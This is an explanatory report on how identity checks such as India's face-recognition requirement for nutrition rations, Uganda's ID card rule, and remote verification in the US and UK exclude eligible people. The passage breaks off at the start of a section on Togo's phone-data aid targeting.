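India runs a separate food programme for pregnant women, new mothers and young children, which checks identity with a phone camera instead of a fingerprint reader. The programme, Integrated Child Development Services, is fifty years old and has about 1.4 million local centres called *anganwadis*. Each is run by a woman from the neighbourhood for a small monthly payment. Children aged three to six eat a cooked meal there. Pregnant women, nursing mothers and younger children receive a *take-home ration*, according to the Ministry of Women and Child Development's *Take Home Ration Distribution Under ICDS* (2025). The National Food Security Act, which also governs the ration shops, sets the standards for this food.

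Since March 2021 the workers have recorded their work in a government app, the Poshan Tracker (*poshan* means nutrition), which replaced eleven paper registers. In May 2026 it had 89.3 million people registered, according to a government factsheet, the Press Information Bureau's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). The factsheet describes the app's identity checks as a way to stop leakage and remove "ghost" entries. Since July 2025 a woman has had to pass a face check in the app before the worker may hand over her ration.

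### The steps to a ration

The check has two stages, according to a ministry statement reprinted in 5 Dariya News' *Annapurna Devi chairs meeting of the Parliamentary Consultative Committee* (2025). The first, onboarding, happens once. The worker runs an e-KYC check on the woman's Aadhaar record, a one-time password goes to the phone number on that record, and the worker takes a live photograph of her to check against the record. If everything matches, the system keeps the new photograph. From the next month, the app compares the woman's face with this stored photograph instead of the one on her Aadhaar record. She also has to blink, so that nobody can pass by holding up a picture of her.

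| Step | What must be true | Who fails |
|---|---|---|
| e-KYC | She has an Aadhaar number and her details are up to date | Women with no Aadhaar number or an old record |
| One-time password | Her registered number still works, and whoever has the phone will read out the code | Women whose husbands took the phone to a distant job, or whose number has lapsed |
| First face match | She still looks like her Aadhaar photograph | Women who enrolled as teenagers, or whom illness or childbirth has changed |
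| Monthly face match | She still looks as she did at onboarding, and can come to the centre | Women whose faces change during pregnancy or after birth |
| The worker's phone, at every step | It has enough memory, a usable camera, good light and, for onboarding, a signal | Everyone at a centre with an old phone or poor reception |

A woman can fail several of these at once. Reporters from Decode, part of the Indian news site BOOM, met one they call Renu and describe her case in the Pulitzer Center's *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food to Pregnant Women Across India* (2026). She is 26 and lives in a village in Jharkhand. Her Aadhaar photograph was taken when she was 18, and her registered phone is with her husband on a building site in Delhi. Ten weeks after she gave birth, her rations stopped because she could not complete the check, and her name came off the list. This also put her four-year-old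 son's meals and pre-school place at risk, because his record depends on hers.

The obvious fix is a new Aadhaar photograph, but getting one can require travel and a working server. Preeti, a pregnant woman in Bihar whose name Decode also changed, twice travelled four kilometres to a government office to update hers. Both times the staff told her that the server was down. By November 2025 she was nine months pregnant and anaemic, and had gone four months without rations. *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026), BOOM's version of the investigation, reports that she had a healthy baby in December but that her name was still missing from the system.

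Renu and Preeti both seem to have failed at the first face match, which uses the Aadhaar photograph. Preeti expected trouble at the monthly match too, because her face would change again after the birth. A gynaecologist confirmed to Decode that pigmentation, weight loss and changes in hair can alter a woman's appearance during and after pregnancy, and said the changes tend to be sharper where malnutrition is common. If a woman completes onboarding late in pregnancy, the app will use the photograph stored then to check her face through months of nursing.

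Workers have learned to make women look more like their stored photographs. In BOOM's *When a Face Scan Decides Who Eats and Who Keeps Their Job*, a worker suggests that a woman pull her scarf over her head, as she wore it in the stored picture. Neelam, a worker in Bihar, instead asks women to remove their scarves and wipe off lipstick and sweat. One match took her nearly ten minutes. Three pregnant women and five nursing mothers had lost their places at her centre because they no longer matched their Aadhaar photographs.

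Decode's article suggests that if one centre in ten had failures similar to those at Neelam's, more than a million women could be affected. The arithmetic is right (140,000 centres × 8 women = 1.12 million), but nobody has measured how many centres have such failures.

The password step also assumes that people will share the code, though banks and police tell them not to. Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women's nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion* quotes a worker in Delhi who said that husbands at work often cannot answer a call and that people hesitate to read out codes because of scams. In her area, 25 people were stuck. She also said that the code was needed at every collection, which contradicts the ministry's account that onboarding happens only once. She had started using the system five months earlier, before it became compulsory, so she may have been describing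 an earlier version of the app.

### What the pilot found

The minister for women and child development, Annapurna Devi, launched a pilot of the face check on 30 August 2024, according to News On AIR's *Annapurna Devi Launches Face Authentication Feature in Nutrition Tracker App* (2024). The pilot covered five states and the city of Chandigarh. In December 2024 the ministry extended the check to the whole country but let workers give out rations without it. An order of 30 May 2025 made it compulsory from 1 July. Down To Earth reported that, the day before the deadline, workers received messages telling them to delete the app and install a new version, which no longer had a "skip" option.

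By then the ministry knew about several of the difficulties. The Pulitzer Center article describes an official reply that Decode obtained under India's Right to Information Act. It lists problems from the August 2024 pilot: workers' phones had only 2 to 3 gigabytes of memory, one-time passwords were hard to receive, and face scans took a long time. According to the reply, developers later "optimised" the app to deal with authentication problems.

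In August 2025 the ministry said that the face check now worked on cheap phones and that monthly matching could take place offline, according to News Nation's *Face capturing, e-KYC completed for 75.12 per cent of eligible beneficiaries*. These changes help with the worker's equipment, but the pilot had also found trouble with passwords, and the changes don't help a woman whose registered phone is in another state.

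Decode's list of problems in the pilot does not include old photographs or changing faces. Timing may partly explain this. Only about four months passed between the pilot's launch and the end of December, by which time the national expansion had begun. That is too short to follow a woman from early pregnancy through birth and nursing, so few participants' faces would have changed much since their onboarding photograph. Old Aadhaar photographs, however, could have caused failures on the first day.

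In March 2025, before the check became compulsory, two members of parliament asked whether the Ministry of Women and Child Development had reviewed the procedure in view of the practical difficulties. The ministry answered that it met regularly with the states and acted on their feedback. In December, another member asked whether people without mobile phones or internet access could still get the full range of services. The ministry's *Digital Technologies in ICDS Scheme* (2025) records the minister of state's reply that the programme had "no entry barriers". She did not explain how a woman without a phone would receive the password.

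The first substantial alternative came on 11 February 2026, seven months after the mandate, when an app update let workers upload a voter card, bank passbook, passport or ration card for a pregnant or nursing woman. A supervisor must approve the document before the woman's name goes on the list, and according to the Pulitzer Center, she must still pass face recognition. The change should help women with a faulty Aadhaar record. It does less for women whose faces have changed, and it does not cover older children.

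### The software that compares the faces

Decode asked Anoop, a researcher at Aalto University in Finland, to examine the app's installation file. He found parts of ML Kit, a free set of tools that Google offers to app developers, including its face *detection* library. This software can find a face in a picture and report where it is, which helps an app tell the user to move closer or hold still, but it does not establish whose face it is.

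Deciding whether two pictures show the same person is a different task, called face *verification*. Software for this typically calculates a similarity score *s* for the two pictures and accepts the match if

s ≥ t

where *t* is a threshold that the developers choose. With a higher threshold, fewer impostors pass and more genuine people fail. A pregnant woman whose face has changed gets a lower score, so her chance of a ration depends partly on where somebody set *t*. The numbers involved make small error rates important. If the system wrongly rejected 1 per cent of 47 million people in one monthly round, 470,000 people would fail, although some would pass on another attempt.

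Rizwan wrote that the face recognition system "runs on" ML Kit. The Pulitzer Center text more carefully describes ML Kit as paired with an undisclosed matching system. Google told Decode that ML Kit "does not have facial recognition capabilities" and cannot identify specific people. The company added that the tool runs on the user's device, so Google cannot see which apps use it, and that developers are responsible for using it properly and lawfully.

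Google's answer is consistent with what Anoop found. An installation file shows which components an app contains, but finding a detection library there does not establish how the app compares faces. Anoop called relying on a tool that detects faces but does not reliably recognise people over time a fundamental design flaw. That criticism would be decisive if ML Kit made the comparison, but nothing suggests that it does. He also objected that genuine people will fail more often the older and poorer their reference photographs are, which is true of any matching software.

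Nobody outside the government knows who built the face-matching component, what threshold it uses or how often it rejects the right person. Since monthly matching works offline, at least some of it presumably runs on the worker's phone. The ministry has not disclosed whether anyone tested it on pregnant women. The Pulitzer Center's *India's Facial Recognition Drive On Hungry Children Is Erasing Them* (2026) reports that the ministry also did not answer Decode's questions about outside evaluations or audits. Without a false rejection rate, it is impossible to tell how many women are turned down because the software fails to match their faces and how many because of a phone or a bad connection.

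### Two percentages that measure different things

Most of the improvement in the ministry's figures between the end of 2025 and six months later comes from a change in what it counted. The figures appeared to show barely half of those eligible getting food through the system at first, and nearly complete success by the later date.

Madhukalya's *2.79 crore anganwadi kids avail benefits of Take-Home Ration scheme* gives the earlier figures (a crore is ten million). Of 47.3 million people eligible for take-home rations, 45.1 million had done their paperwork and 27.9 million had received rations through face recognition. The article gives these shares as 91.38 and 52.68 per cent, and other publications have repeated the second figure. But the counts work out at 95 and 59 per cent, and the printed percentages would require totals of about 49 and 53 million eligible people.

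In June 2026, 97.87 per cent of 43.7 million "active eligible" people had completed e-KYC and face matching, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). This figure does not count people who received food, so it is comparable to the 95 per cent who had finished their paperwork in December, not the 59 per cent who had collected a ration. The ministry gave no June figure for rations collected through face recognition, so it is unknown whether the 59 per cent has risen or fallen.

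The two measures can differ widely. Some centres in Jharkhand had received no food for two months, but workers told Decode that women still came for face scans because they would lose their place on the list if they stayed away too long. These women count as matched even though they receive no food.

December's low figure needs the same caution. Decode described nearly half of eligible people as "locked out". That month, 19.4 million people (41 per cent) had not received rations through face recognition, but only 2.2 million of them had not finished their paperwork. The other 17.2 million had finished it but had no ration recorded through the system. Some of them will have failed a monthly match. Others may have found the centre out of stock, lived in a state that distributes less often, or received food from a worker who skipped the check. The published figures do not separate these groups.

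The completion rate on its own can be tracked over time. The August 2025 figures come from News Nation, the November figures from Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir Records 89 Per Cent Take-Home Ration Beneficiary Verification Under FRS*, and the June figures from Kashmir Life's *98.30 Per Cent e-KYC, Face Matching Achieved in Jammu Kashmir*.

| Date | People on the list | Completed e-KYC and face check | Rate |
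|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | 49.1 million | 36.9 million | 75.1% |
| 30 November 2025 | 47.7 million | 44.4 million | 93.2% |
| June 2026 | 43.7 million | 42.8 million | 97.9% |

Between August and November, the rate rose mainly because 7.5 million more people completed the check. By June, the number who had completed it had fallen by about 1.6 million, but the rate had risen by almost five points because the list had shrunk by 4 million. June's 42.8 million would be 90 per cent of November's list, which is lower than November's rate.

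Suppose a centre has 100 people on its list and 90 of them have passed the face check. If the worker deletes eight of the ten who have not, the pass rate rises from 90 per cent to 97.8 per cent (90 ÷ 92), even though nobody new has passed the check or received any food.

Workers told Decode that such deletions happen. They said supervisors press them to show "100% FRS completion" (FRS stands for facial recognition system) on the government's dashboard. Supervisors often tell them to remove people who repeatedly fail, at least three or four women per centre, and to add others who can pass, the workers said.

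The cause of the 4 million fall is not established. People regularly leave the list for ordinary reasons, such as when women stop nursing or when children turn three and move from take-home rations to cooked meals. The list also shrinks, without anyone losing an entitlement, if fewer babies are born or fewer families register. Officials may have removed real duplicates, which was one of the aims. "Active" in the later figure may also be a narrower category than "eligible" in the earlier ones. Decode interviewed more than 15 workers in three states, which is enough to establish that some deletions followed failed checks but not to estimate how many. The ministry has not published a count of departures by reason, which would settle much of this.

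In June, 932,322 people on the list had not completed the check. Completion rates ranged from 75 per cent in Arunachal Pradesh, in the mountainous north-east, to 99.94 per cent in Karnataka, where 1,504 of 2.3 million people were unmatched. Karnataka's rate could reflect patient work by anganwadi staff or the removal of everyone who failed. Two members of parliament, Mansoor Ali Khan and Priyanka Gandhi Vadra, asked how many people had received their food late or not at all because of the checks. The ministry gave the completion rate instead, South First reported, and Khan said he would ask again.

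### The ministry's case

The ministry argues that the check ensures food reaches the people it is meant for, and that its design already allows for poor infrastructure. Its parliamentary replies of summer 2026, as South First and Kashmir Life describe them, name three main provisions:

- Workers can match faces offline and upload the results within five days.
- A woman needs the one-time password only once in her whole time on the programme.
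- A registered woman who cannot come to the centre can nominate someone to collect her ration.

These are improvements on the ration shops of Jharkhand, where most machines needed a connection for every sale and someone from the household had to appear in person. They mostly help women who have already completed onboarding. A woman needs a password only once, but Renu could not get one. The nominee option would suit a woman on bed rest, but it is for registered women, and by then Renu was off the list.

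Offline matching also seems to work less smoothly than the ministry describes. Decode surveyed 163 workers, and three-quarters reported frequent network failures during face recognition, according to the Pulitzer Center. Each attempt took more than three minutes. The sample is small compared with the 1.4 million workers, and the answers do not separate onboarding from monthly matching. Some workers pay to get round the problem. Anna, a worker in Jharkhand who earns 10,500 rupees a month, spends nearly 1,000 of that taking women to an office 12 kilometres away where the signal is strong enough.

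An override would help the women whom these provisions miss. Kashmir Life reported that the ministry, in its reply with the November figures, said workers could still give out rations without face authentication. That is hard to reconcile with the removal of the "skip" option in July, and it conflicts with a message obtained by Decode in which a supervisor told workers to stop giving rations to children aged three to six without the check. The supervisor also warned that supplies from the next month would depend on how many people had passed. Under that rule, a worker who feeds an unmatched child gets no extra food. The Ministry of Women and Child Development has also advised states to stop using paper registers, which would be the simplest way to record a ration given without face authentication.

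It is not known whether the check prevents much fraud, and the ministry has published no count of the false claims it has stopped. Reetika Khera, the economist who studied leakage from the ration shops, told Decode that there was no rigorous evidence of how much food was being stolen from this programme. Tyagi (2026), in *AI in Welfare Systems*, views face recognition more favourably, crediting it with creating an audit trail, needing little special equipment and helping people whose fingerprint checks fail. But she points out that being eligible is no longer enough when a person must also pass a check at every collection, and she wants the system to keep human oversight and offline alternatives.

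### Children aged three to six

The same order of May 2025 extended the checks to children aged three to six, who get cooked meals and pre-school teaching at the centres. Young children's Aadhaar records contain no fingerprints or iris scans, so the ministry lets a parent or guardian take the face check for a child up to six. This avoids wrongly assuming that young children have biometric records, but it wrongly assumes that every parent can complete the check, and the child's place now depends on the parent's phone, photograph and face.

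Ruhi, a four-year-old in Jharkhand whose name Decode changed, could not register through her mother, who no longer resembles her own Aadhaar photograph. The family tried the only other route, getting Ruhi her own Aadhaar number, which requires a birth certificate. The government does not recognise the certificate from the private hospital where she was born, and her parents, who are day labourers, cannot afford the fees and paperwork for an official one. The programme's 2022 rules do not require Aadhaar for children, the Pulitzer Center notes, but workers in three states reported pressure to enrol each child with a separate number.

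Ruhi still eats at the centre because its worker, Shyamla Devi, feeds 42 children with supplies for the 30 on her list. The app had dropped the other 12, at least four of them after their mothers repeatedly failed the face check. Sharing the food means smaller portions for everyone. It also hides the shortage, because the official record shows only 30 children and food for 30.

The Bombay High Court ordered in 2018 and 2021 that people should get their food grain whether or not their records were linked to Aadhaar. In December 2025, six unions of anganwadi workers in the state of Maharashtra asked the same court to stop compulsory face checks for take-home rations. Their members serve 2.8 million children and more than 900,000 pregnant and nursing women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *No Match* (2026).

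### Pensioners in Rajasthan

*No Match* is mainly about pensioners in Rajasthan, a desert state in north-west India, who must prove once a year that they are alive. Ghisi Devi, who is about ninety and bedridden, had to use the face check because her fingers are too bent for a scanner and she has no phone linked to her Aadhaar record. She is hard of hearing and could not follow the instruction to blink, and her room was too dark for the camera. Her grandson carried her outside and propped her against a wall in full sun, where the match finally succeeded.

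Between January and April 2025, 69 per cent of face authentication requests at the state department that pays pensions succeeded, compared with 76 per cent of fingerprint requests. These figures count attempts, and one person may account for several failures. One-time passwords succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, but officials do not accept them for pensions because a family could keep entering the codes after the pensioner had died. A woman needs both a one-time password and a face match to get started in the nutrition programme.

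Before releasing the pensioners' app in 2023, officials tried it on 15 to 20 people in Jaipur, the state capital, which has more than 600,000 pensioners. Even a random sample of 20 could easily have missed a common problem. If one pensioner in twenty were unable to pass, there would be about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) that the sample included none of them.

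## Identity documents as a condition of service in Uganda, Britain and the United States

In the Indian programmes, a machine compares part of a person's body with a record. Other services exclude people more simply, by requiring a particular identity document. Staff at public health centres in Uganda ask to see the national identity card, a check that needs no software. In Britain and the United States, people often photograph a passport or driving licence with a phone, and software accepts or rejects it. Both arrangements assume that everyone entitled to the service has an accepted document.

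### One card in Uganda

Uganda launched its national digital identity system, Ndaga Muntu, in 2014. The government promised every Ugandan an identity number and card, and built a central database of personal details, fingerprints and face photographs. The main account of what followed is *Chased Away and Left to Die* (2021), by the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University's law school. The centre researched it for seven months with two Ugandan organisations, the Initiative for Social and Economic Rights and Unwanted Witness.

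Uganda's Registration of Persons Act of 2015 requires institutions that provide public services to ask for a person's national identity card or its number, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights gateway or gatekeeper*. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice found that patients have had to show the card at public health centres since 2019, and that health workers have turned away people without one, including pregnant women. Older people also need the card to receive the Senior Citizens' Grant, a cash payment that is often their only income.

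The government's target was for every Ugandan to have a card. The health centres' rule assumed that everyone already had one, which requirements engineering calls a domain assumption, but the government had not yet met its target. Global Press Journal, drawing on the same research, reported that by 2021 as many as a third of adults had not received an ID, mainly because of bureaucratic failures.

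Before the rule, people could show a voter card, a driver's permit, a baptismal card or some other document. An invented example gives an idea of how much difference a longer list makes. Suppose two-thirds of adults hold the national ID, half hold a voter card and 30 per cent hold a baptismal card. If holding one document has no bearing on holding another, the share with none of the three is

1/3 × 1/2 × 0.7 ≈ 12 per cent

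compared with 33 per cent who lack the national ID. The real benefit would be smaller, because people who lack one official document often lack others. An extra document helps most when people get it in a different way. A church issues baptismal cards, so a woman whom the registration office never reached may still have one.

At least 50,000 of the 200,000 older people eligible for the Senior Citizens' Grant could not get it, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice. Some had tried to register but failed because years of manual labour had worn away their fingerprints. One woman was told that the system could not take her picture because of her grey hair. It is unclear whether the camera or the official was at fault, but either way she could not get a card. A health worker can check a card by eye, but getting one depended on the same kind of equipment as in Jharkhand's ration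 shops.

The grant also depends on the birth date in the record, because it is for people over 80. Suppose a woman born in 1938 has no birth certificate, and a clerk enters her birth year as 1948. In 2021 she is 83, but her card gives her age as 73, so she must wait seven more years for the grant. A count of people without cards would miss her because she has a valid one. Correcting the date would require evidence of her age, which she lacked when she registered.

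Registration could also cost money. An older woman who lives outside Kampala, the capital, and speaks only Luganda told Global Press Journal that an official had offered to help her for 5,000 shillings, about $1.40. She did not have the money. Officials later came to her home and took down her details, but no card arrived.

The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice attributes the exclusion to the system's original purpose, national security. This is plausible, since a security agency may prefer to withhold a card until it is sure who someone is, and the delay does the agency little harm. But a woman in labour cannot wait for the agency to confirm her identity. The researchers urged the government to stop requiring the card for health care and social protection, and Ugandan civil society groups took their objections to court.

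### How a remote identity check works

A remote check is meant to establish, as a clerk does at a counter, that a document is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it. A full check has roughly six steps, though products differ in order and detail.

1. **Choosing a document.** The person picks a type from a list, such as a passport or driving licence. The designers assume that everyone has at least one listed document and that it has not expired.
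2. **Photographing it.** The person takes a picture with a phone, and software rejects images that are blurred, cropped or spoiled by glare. This takes a reasonable camera, good light, steady hands and a connection for sending the picture.
3. **Reading it and looking for forgery.** Software extracts the name, birth date and document number, then compares the layout and security features with what it expects for that type. A cracked card can fail, as can a genuine one in a design that the software does not know.
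4. **Taking a selfie and passing a liveness test.** The person takes a picture or short video of their own face. Software looks for signs that the face is live, such as the blink that India's nutrition app requires. Some versions give instructions, which the person has to be able to see or hear and then follow.
5. **Comparing the faces.** A matching program compares the selfie with the photograph on the document, much as in India's nutrition programme. The person must still look like a picture that may be many years old.
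6. **Comparing the details with other records.** The service looks for the same name, birth date and address in a credit file, a phone company's records, an electoral register or a government database. It may also ask questions that only the right person should be able to answer, such as which bank issued a certain loan.

The last step can exclude even someone whose documents are in order. A person who has never borrowed money may have almost no credit file. Someone who moves between friends' homes has no stable address to match, and a wife whose husband's name is on every bill may appear in few records at the address where she has lived for decades. Biometric Update's *Governments use of digital verification must ensure equal access to services* quotes a description of such people as having "sparse document trails". They often have low incomes.

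In Uganda, a sympathetic nurse could in principle look at a baptismal card and treat a patient without the required identity document. Remote software can accept only the kinds of evidence its developers included, and a person it rejects may never reach anyone who can make an exception.

### How often the checks reject genuine people

The best public evidence on error rates in remote identity verification comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides buildings, purchasing and shared technology to other US federal agencies. The GSA recruited people across the United States and its territories to try commercial verification products on their own phones. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analyses the results for five vendors.

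Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people completed the tests. Each photographed an identity card and took a selfie for all five vendors, in random order, without learning whether they had passed. Researchers reviewed every transaction by hand to exclude fraud, so almost every rejection was of a genuine person using their own document.

This design is more demanding than a test of face-matching software alone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, runs large tests of such software on existing collections of photographs. Those tests don't cover the difficulty of photographing a licence at home in poor light. Three of the five vendors used face-matching algorithms that the laboratory had tested.

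| Vendor's code name | Genuine people rejected | Range in which a group's rate counts as equitable | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin, rejected more often |
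| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

Even the best product turned away about one genuine person in ten, though its individual parts may work well. Fatima and colleagues list five places where a rejection can occur: image capture, the quality check, document verification, face matching and the liveness test. Small failures add up, as with the five domain assumptions behind a food ration. If just over 2 per cent of genuine people were rejected at each place, and they were different people each time, the total would be about one in ten.

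In real use, people can often try again. If failures were random, a second attempt would cut Marmot's failure rate from 10.5 per cent to about 1 per cent. Retaking the photo may well correct blur, but it won't help if the licence itself is scratched. The study did not measure how many people would eventually pass.

The ranges in the table come from a statistical test for unequal treatment. The difficulty is that the study compared 13 groups, defined by race or ethnicity, gender, age and skin tone. With an ordinary 5 per cent test on each, and if the groups were independent, there would be a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹³) of finding at least one difference where none existed. Fatima and colleagues therefore set one wider margin for each vendor. They drew a new sample from the participants at random, allowing repeats, and noted the largest amount by which any group's rejection rate changed.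 After 1,000 rounds they took as their margin *M* the amount that 97.5 per cent of the rounds stayed below. A product is inequitable, on their definition, if any group's rate falls outside

average rejection rate ± *M*

Hedgehog stayed within its range for every group although it rejected more than half of all participants. The test compares groups with the average, so a product that rejected everybody would also pass. The test can also miss real differences. Badger's margin was almost eight points, so a group's rejection rate could be one and a half times the average without counting as unequal treatment. The group with the darkest skin had only 576 participants, and its rejection rates were also close to the upper limit for Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog. Earlier GSA tests had found "disproportionately high" false rejection rates for African Americans, according to FedScoop's *GSA tests find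 facial matching tech has ‘disproportionately high’ false rejection rates*.

The study identifies products only by code names, so an agency cannot learn from it which one to avoid. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reports that the GSA's privacy assessment for the project names six companies (TransUnion, Socure, Jumio, LexisNexis, Incode and red violet), but nothing connects them to the code names. Nextgov described the results as preliminary. The GSA planned to work out which step rejected the most people, and whether people with newer or more expensive phones did better. The answers affect which fix to choose, because a fairer face-matching algorithm will help very little if most failures come from cheap cameras.

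The true rates for the public are probably higher. The results exclude people who gave up partway, for technical or personal reasons, and Fatima and colleagues acknowledge that those who finished may have been more comfortable with the technology. More fundamentally, everyone in the study had an identity card and a phone to photograph it with, so the study cannot show what happens to people who lack either.

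Many Americans would fail a remote identity check before taking a photograph because they lack the documents. Biometric Update quotes an estimate that nearly 11 per cent of Americans of colour have no citizenship documents readily available. This is only a rough guide to who would fail, because most remote checks accept a driving licence, which does not prove citizenship. But if one in ten of an agency's clients lacked an accepted document or a usable phone, even Marmot would pass only about 81 per cent of all clients at the first attempt (0.9 × 0.895).

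### What British providers offer instead

Britain leaves most identity checking to private companies, which can apply for certification under government rules. As of July 2026, the official register listed 46 providers with 64 certified services, according to the Office for Digital Identities and Attributes (OfDIA, 2026), which oversees the market. People use these services to prove their right to work or rent a home, among other things. The government's stated aim is that "anyone who chooses to use a digital identity can use one" (OfDIA, *Publishing the second year of inclusion data*, 2025).

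Every certified provider must answer an annual survey on inclusion. OfDIA published the results of the third round in October 2026 and described "continued progress" in its announcement. Trade press coverage was less positive. McConvey (2026), in *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag*, identified gaps in alternatives to biometrics, testing across demographic groups and inclusive ways of verifying people. The previous round had found weaknesses in the same areas, and OfDIA's *Inclusion monitoring report findings 2025* (2025) gives figures from 47 organisations with a live service.

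The document requirement comes partly from the British government. Its guidance on proving identity sets out levels of confidence from low to very high, and digital right-to-work and right-to-rent checks require medium. The Office for Digital Identities and Attributes (OfDIA) says that people without a passport or driving licence are less likely to reach that level. The government therefore acknowledges in writing that the checks assume documents some people lack, but what those people can do instead remains unresolved.

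One possibility is *vouching*, where someone who knows the person confirms their identity. Three of the 47 organisations accepted it, one more than the year before, and all three had fewer than ten employees. Five let a representative act for someone else, for example under a power of attorney.

Other alternatives are more common, but many organisations do not offer them. Nearly all the organisations used biometrics, and 52 per cent of those that did offered another route to people who did not want a face scan. Just under half offered help by telephone or in person, and only five offered it in person. Twenty-five organisations let other businesses put their own brand on the service, so a rejected tenant may see only the letting agent's name and not know whom to ask.

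The survey also asked why people fail. Providers could choose several common reasons:

| Reason for failed checks | Providers naming it |
|---|---|
| The person lacked the necessary identity evidence | 21 |
| The information was inaccurate | 13 |
| The technology failed | 12 |
| The provider suspected fraud | 12 |

These figures count companies, and one company may check far more people than another. Still, more providers named missing evidence than any other reason, and better cameras and face matching cannot solve that problem. Missing evidence was also the second most common reason people abandoned a single-use check, after not understanding how to complete it.

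OfDIA's evidence on bias is hard to interpret. No organisation reported skipping bias testing, and 32 said they had tested in conditions similar to real use. Yet only 41 per cent had accuracy figures for different demographic groups, up from 30 per cent the year before. Perhaps the suppliers of the face-matching software do the tests and keep the details. Thirteen organisations reported using in-house methods, which followed no recognised standard.

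The survey is weaker on infrastructure. In 2025 OfDIA dropped its questions about what technology a person needs and the oldest phone operating system each app supports, because the 2024 answers were inconsistent or added little. Because of a technical error, some organisations also did not receive the question about accepted documents. OfDIA surveyed providers, not the public, and some respondents seem not to have known their own service well, since 23 per cent could not say whether it met the main accessibility guidelines for websites.

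Providers most often named cost and a lack of access to government data as the obstacles to including more people. Access to data may improve under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows public bodies to share a person's records with a certified provider when that person asks. A tax or benefit record might then stand in for a passport. OfDIA reports that the government has laid a draft code of practice for this sharing before Parliament. The change would help people with good government records more than those whose records are wrong or who have had little contact with public offices.

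The British government had planned its own digital ID scheme. In March 2026 a minister, James Frith, told Parliament that about 1.5 million people in the UK were digitally excluded and promised an "ambitious inclusion programme" to go with the scheme, according to Parallel Parliament's *Proof of Identity* (2026). The government abandoned its proposals in July, according to *Managing digital identity* by the National Audit Office (NAO), Britain's public spending watchdog. The certified private services continue to operate.

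### Fraud, travel and Social Security

There is a serious case for remote identity checks. Without them, an agency can ask people to come to an office, which is slow and can be very hard for someone who is disabled or lives far away, or it can ask for a name, birth date and Social Security number, which criminals can buy. Fatima and colleagues use this argument to defend error rates above 10 per cent. Burt (2026) reports in *UK watchdog says digital identity can be built with existing foundations* that Britain's National Audit Office also believes digital identity can reduce fraud and make public services more efficient.

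It is less clear how much fraud the checks stop. The GSA study's organisers submitted known fraudulent transactions so that vendors could not do well by letting everyone through, but Fatima and colleagues left these out of their analysis, so the study's results don't show how much fraud was caught. Marmot may have rejected the fewest genuine people because its software is better, or because it is more lenient with everybody. Choosing between the vendors would require knowing how often each one accepts fraudulent transactions as well as how often it rejects genuine people.

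The fraud figures in this example are invented. Suppose a million people apply for a benefit online and 2 per cent are impostors. Suppose also that a check stops 90 per cent of the impostors and, like Marmot, rejects 10.5 per cent of genuine applicants.

| | Genuine applicants | Impostors |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 980,000 | 20,000 |
| Pass | 877,100 | 2,000 |
| Fail | 102,900 | 18,000 |

The check stops 18,000 impostors and saves 877,100 genuine applicants a trip to an office. It also rejects 102,900 genuine applicants. They make up about 85 per cent of those who fail, so an official who assumes that a person who fails is an impostor will usually be wrong. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on what the rejected genuine applicants can do next. If they can go to a nearby office, they lose only some time. If the agency has closed that office because most people now apply online, they may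 lose the benefit altogether.

US agencies have been under pressure both to prevent fraud and to keep services accessible. The Progressive Policy Institute (2024), a Washington think tank, warns of a "digital verification divide" between people who can prove their identity remotely and people who cannot. It also cites a September 2023 report in which the inspector general for the US tax service doubted that Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, could stop the kinds of fraud agencies faced. Stricter checks would address that concern, but they would widen the divide unless the technology also improved.

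The largest test of these checks may be the Social Security Administration, which pays Americans' retirement and disability benefits. Kimery (2026), in *US Social Security becomes major test of digital identity at scale*, reports that it has reached 105 million online accounts and that people prove their identity through Login.gov or a private company, ID.me. The GSA's error rates cannot be assumed to apply to either service, because ID.me is not among the six companies named in the privacy assessment and the code names hide which products the others supplied. But even if the number of people who tried and failed to open an account equalled only 1 per cent of the accounts, that would be about a million people.

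The 105 million are people who succeeded in opening an online account. The total leaves out those who gave up when asked for a selfie or had no licence to photograph, and it includes workers who opened an account years before retirement. The agency is better placed than most to find out who is missing, because it has a list of everyone it pays. It could draw a random sample of beneficiaries without an online account and ask them, by post or in person, whether they had tried to open one and what had stopped them. The survey would still miss people who never managed to claim a benefit.

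## Choosing aid recipients from phone records in Togo

In 2020 the government of Togo, in West Africa, used a model to analyze people's phone records and estimate how poor they were. These estimates determined who qualified for aid. People also needed a phone to apply for the aid and to receive it.

About 8 million people live in Togo, more than half of them below the international poverty line. In April 2020, after a COVID-19 lockdown stopped many people from working, the government launched a cash programme called Novissi, which means "solidarity" in the Ewé language. People could apply and be paid without meeting an official. They applied by dialling a code on any mobile phone, even a basic one, and answering questions in a text menu. The programme paid about $20 a month in *mobile money*, a balance on a phone account that people can spend or exchange for cash.

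The government had no social registry, which is a list of households with information about how poor they are, and its last census had not asked about wealth. Its voter register, updated in late 2019, did record people's home area and occupation. In the first phase, the government paid about 510,000 informal workers registered in and around Lomé, the capital. It then worked with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, to extend the programme to the rural poor. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they helped choose the recipients and how well the method worked.

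### How the model chose people

The government wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. The selection had four steps.

1. The researchers took existing estimates of wealth for every 2.4-kilometre square of the country. These came from a model that had learned from household surveys in neighbouring countries how wealth relates to what satellite pictures show. Averaging the squares in each canton, weighted by population, gave a ranking of cantons.
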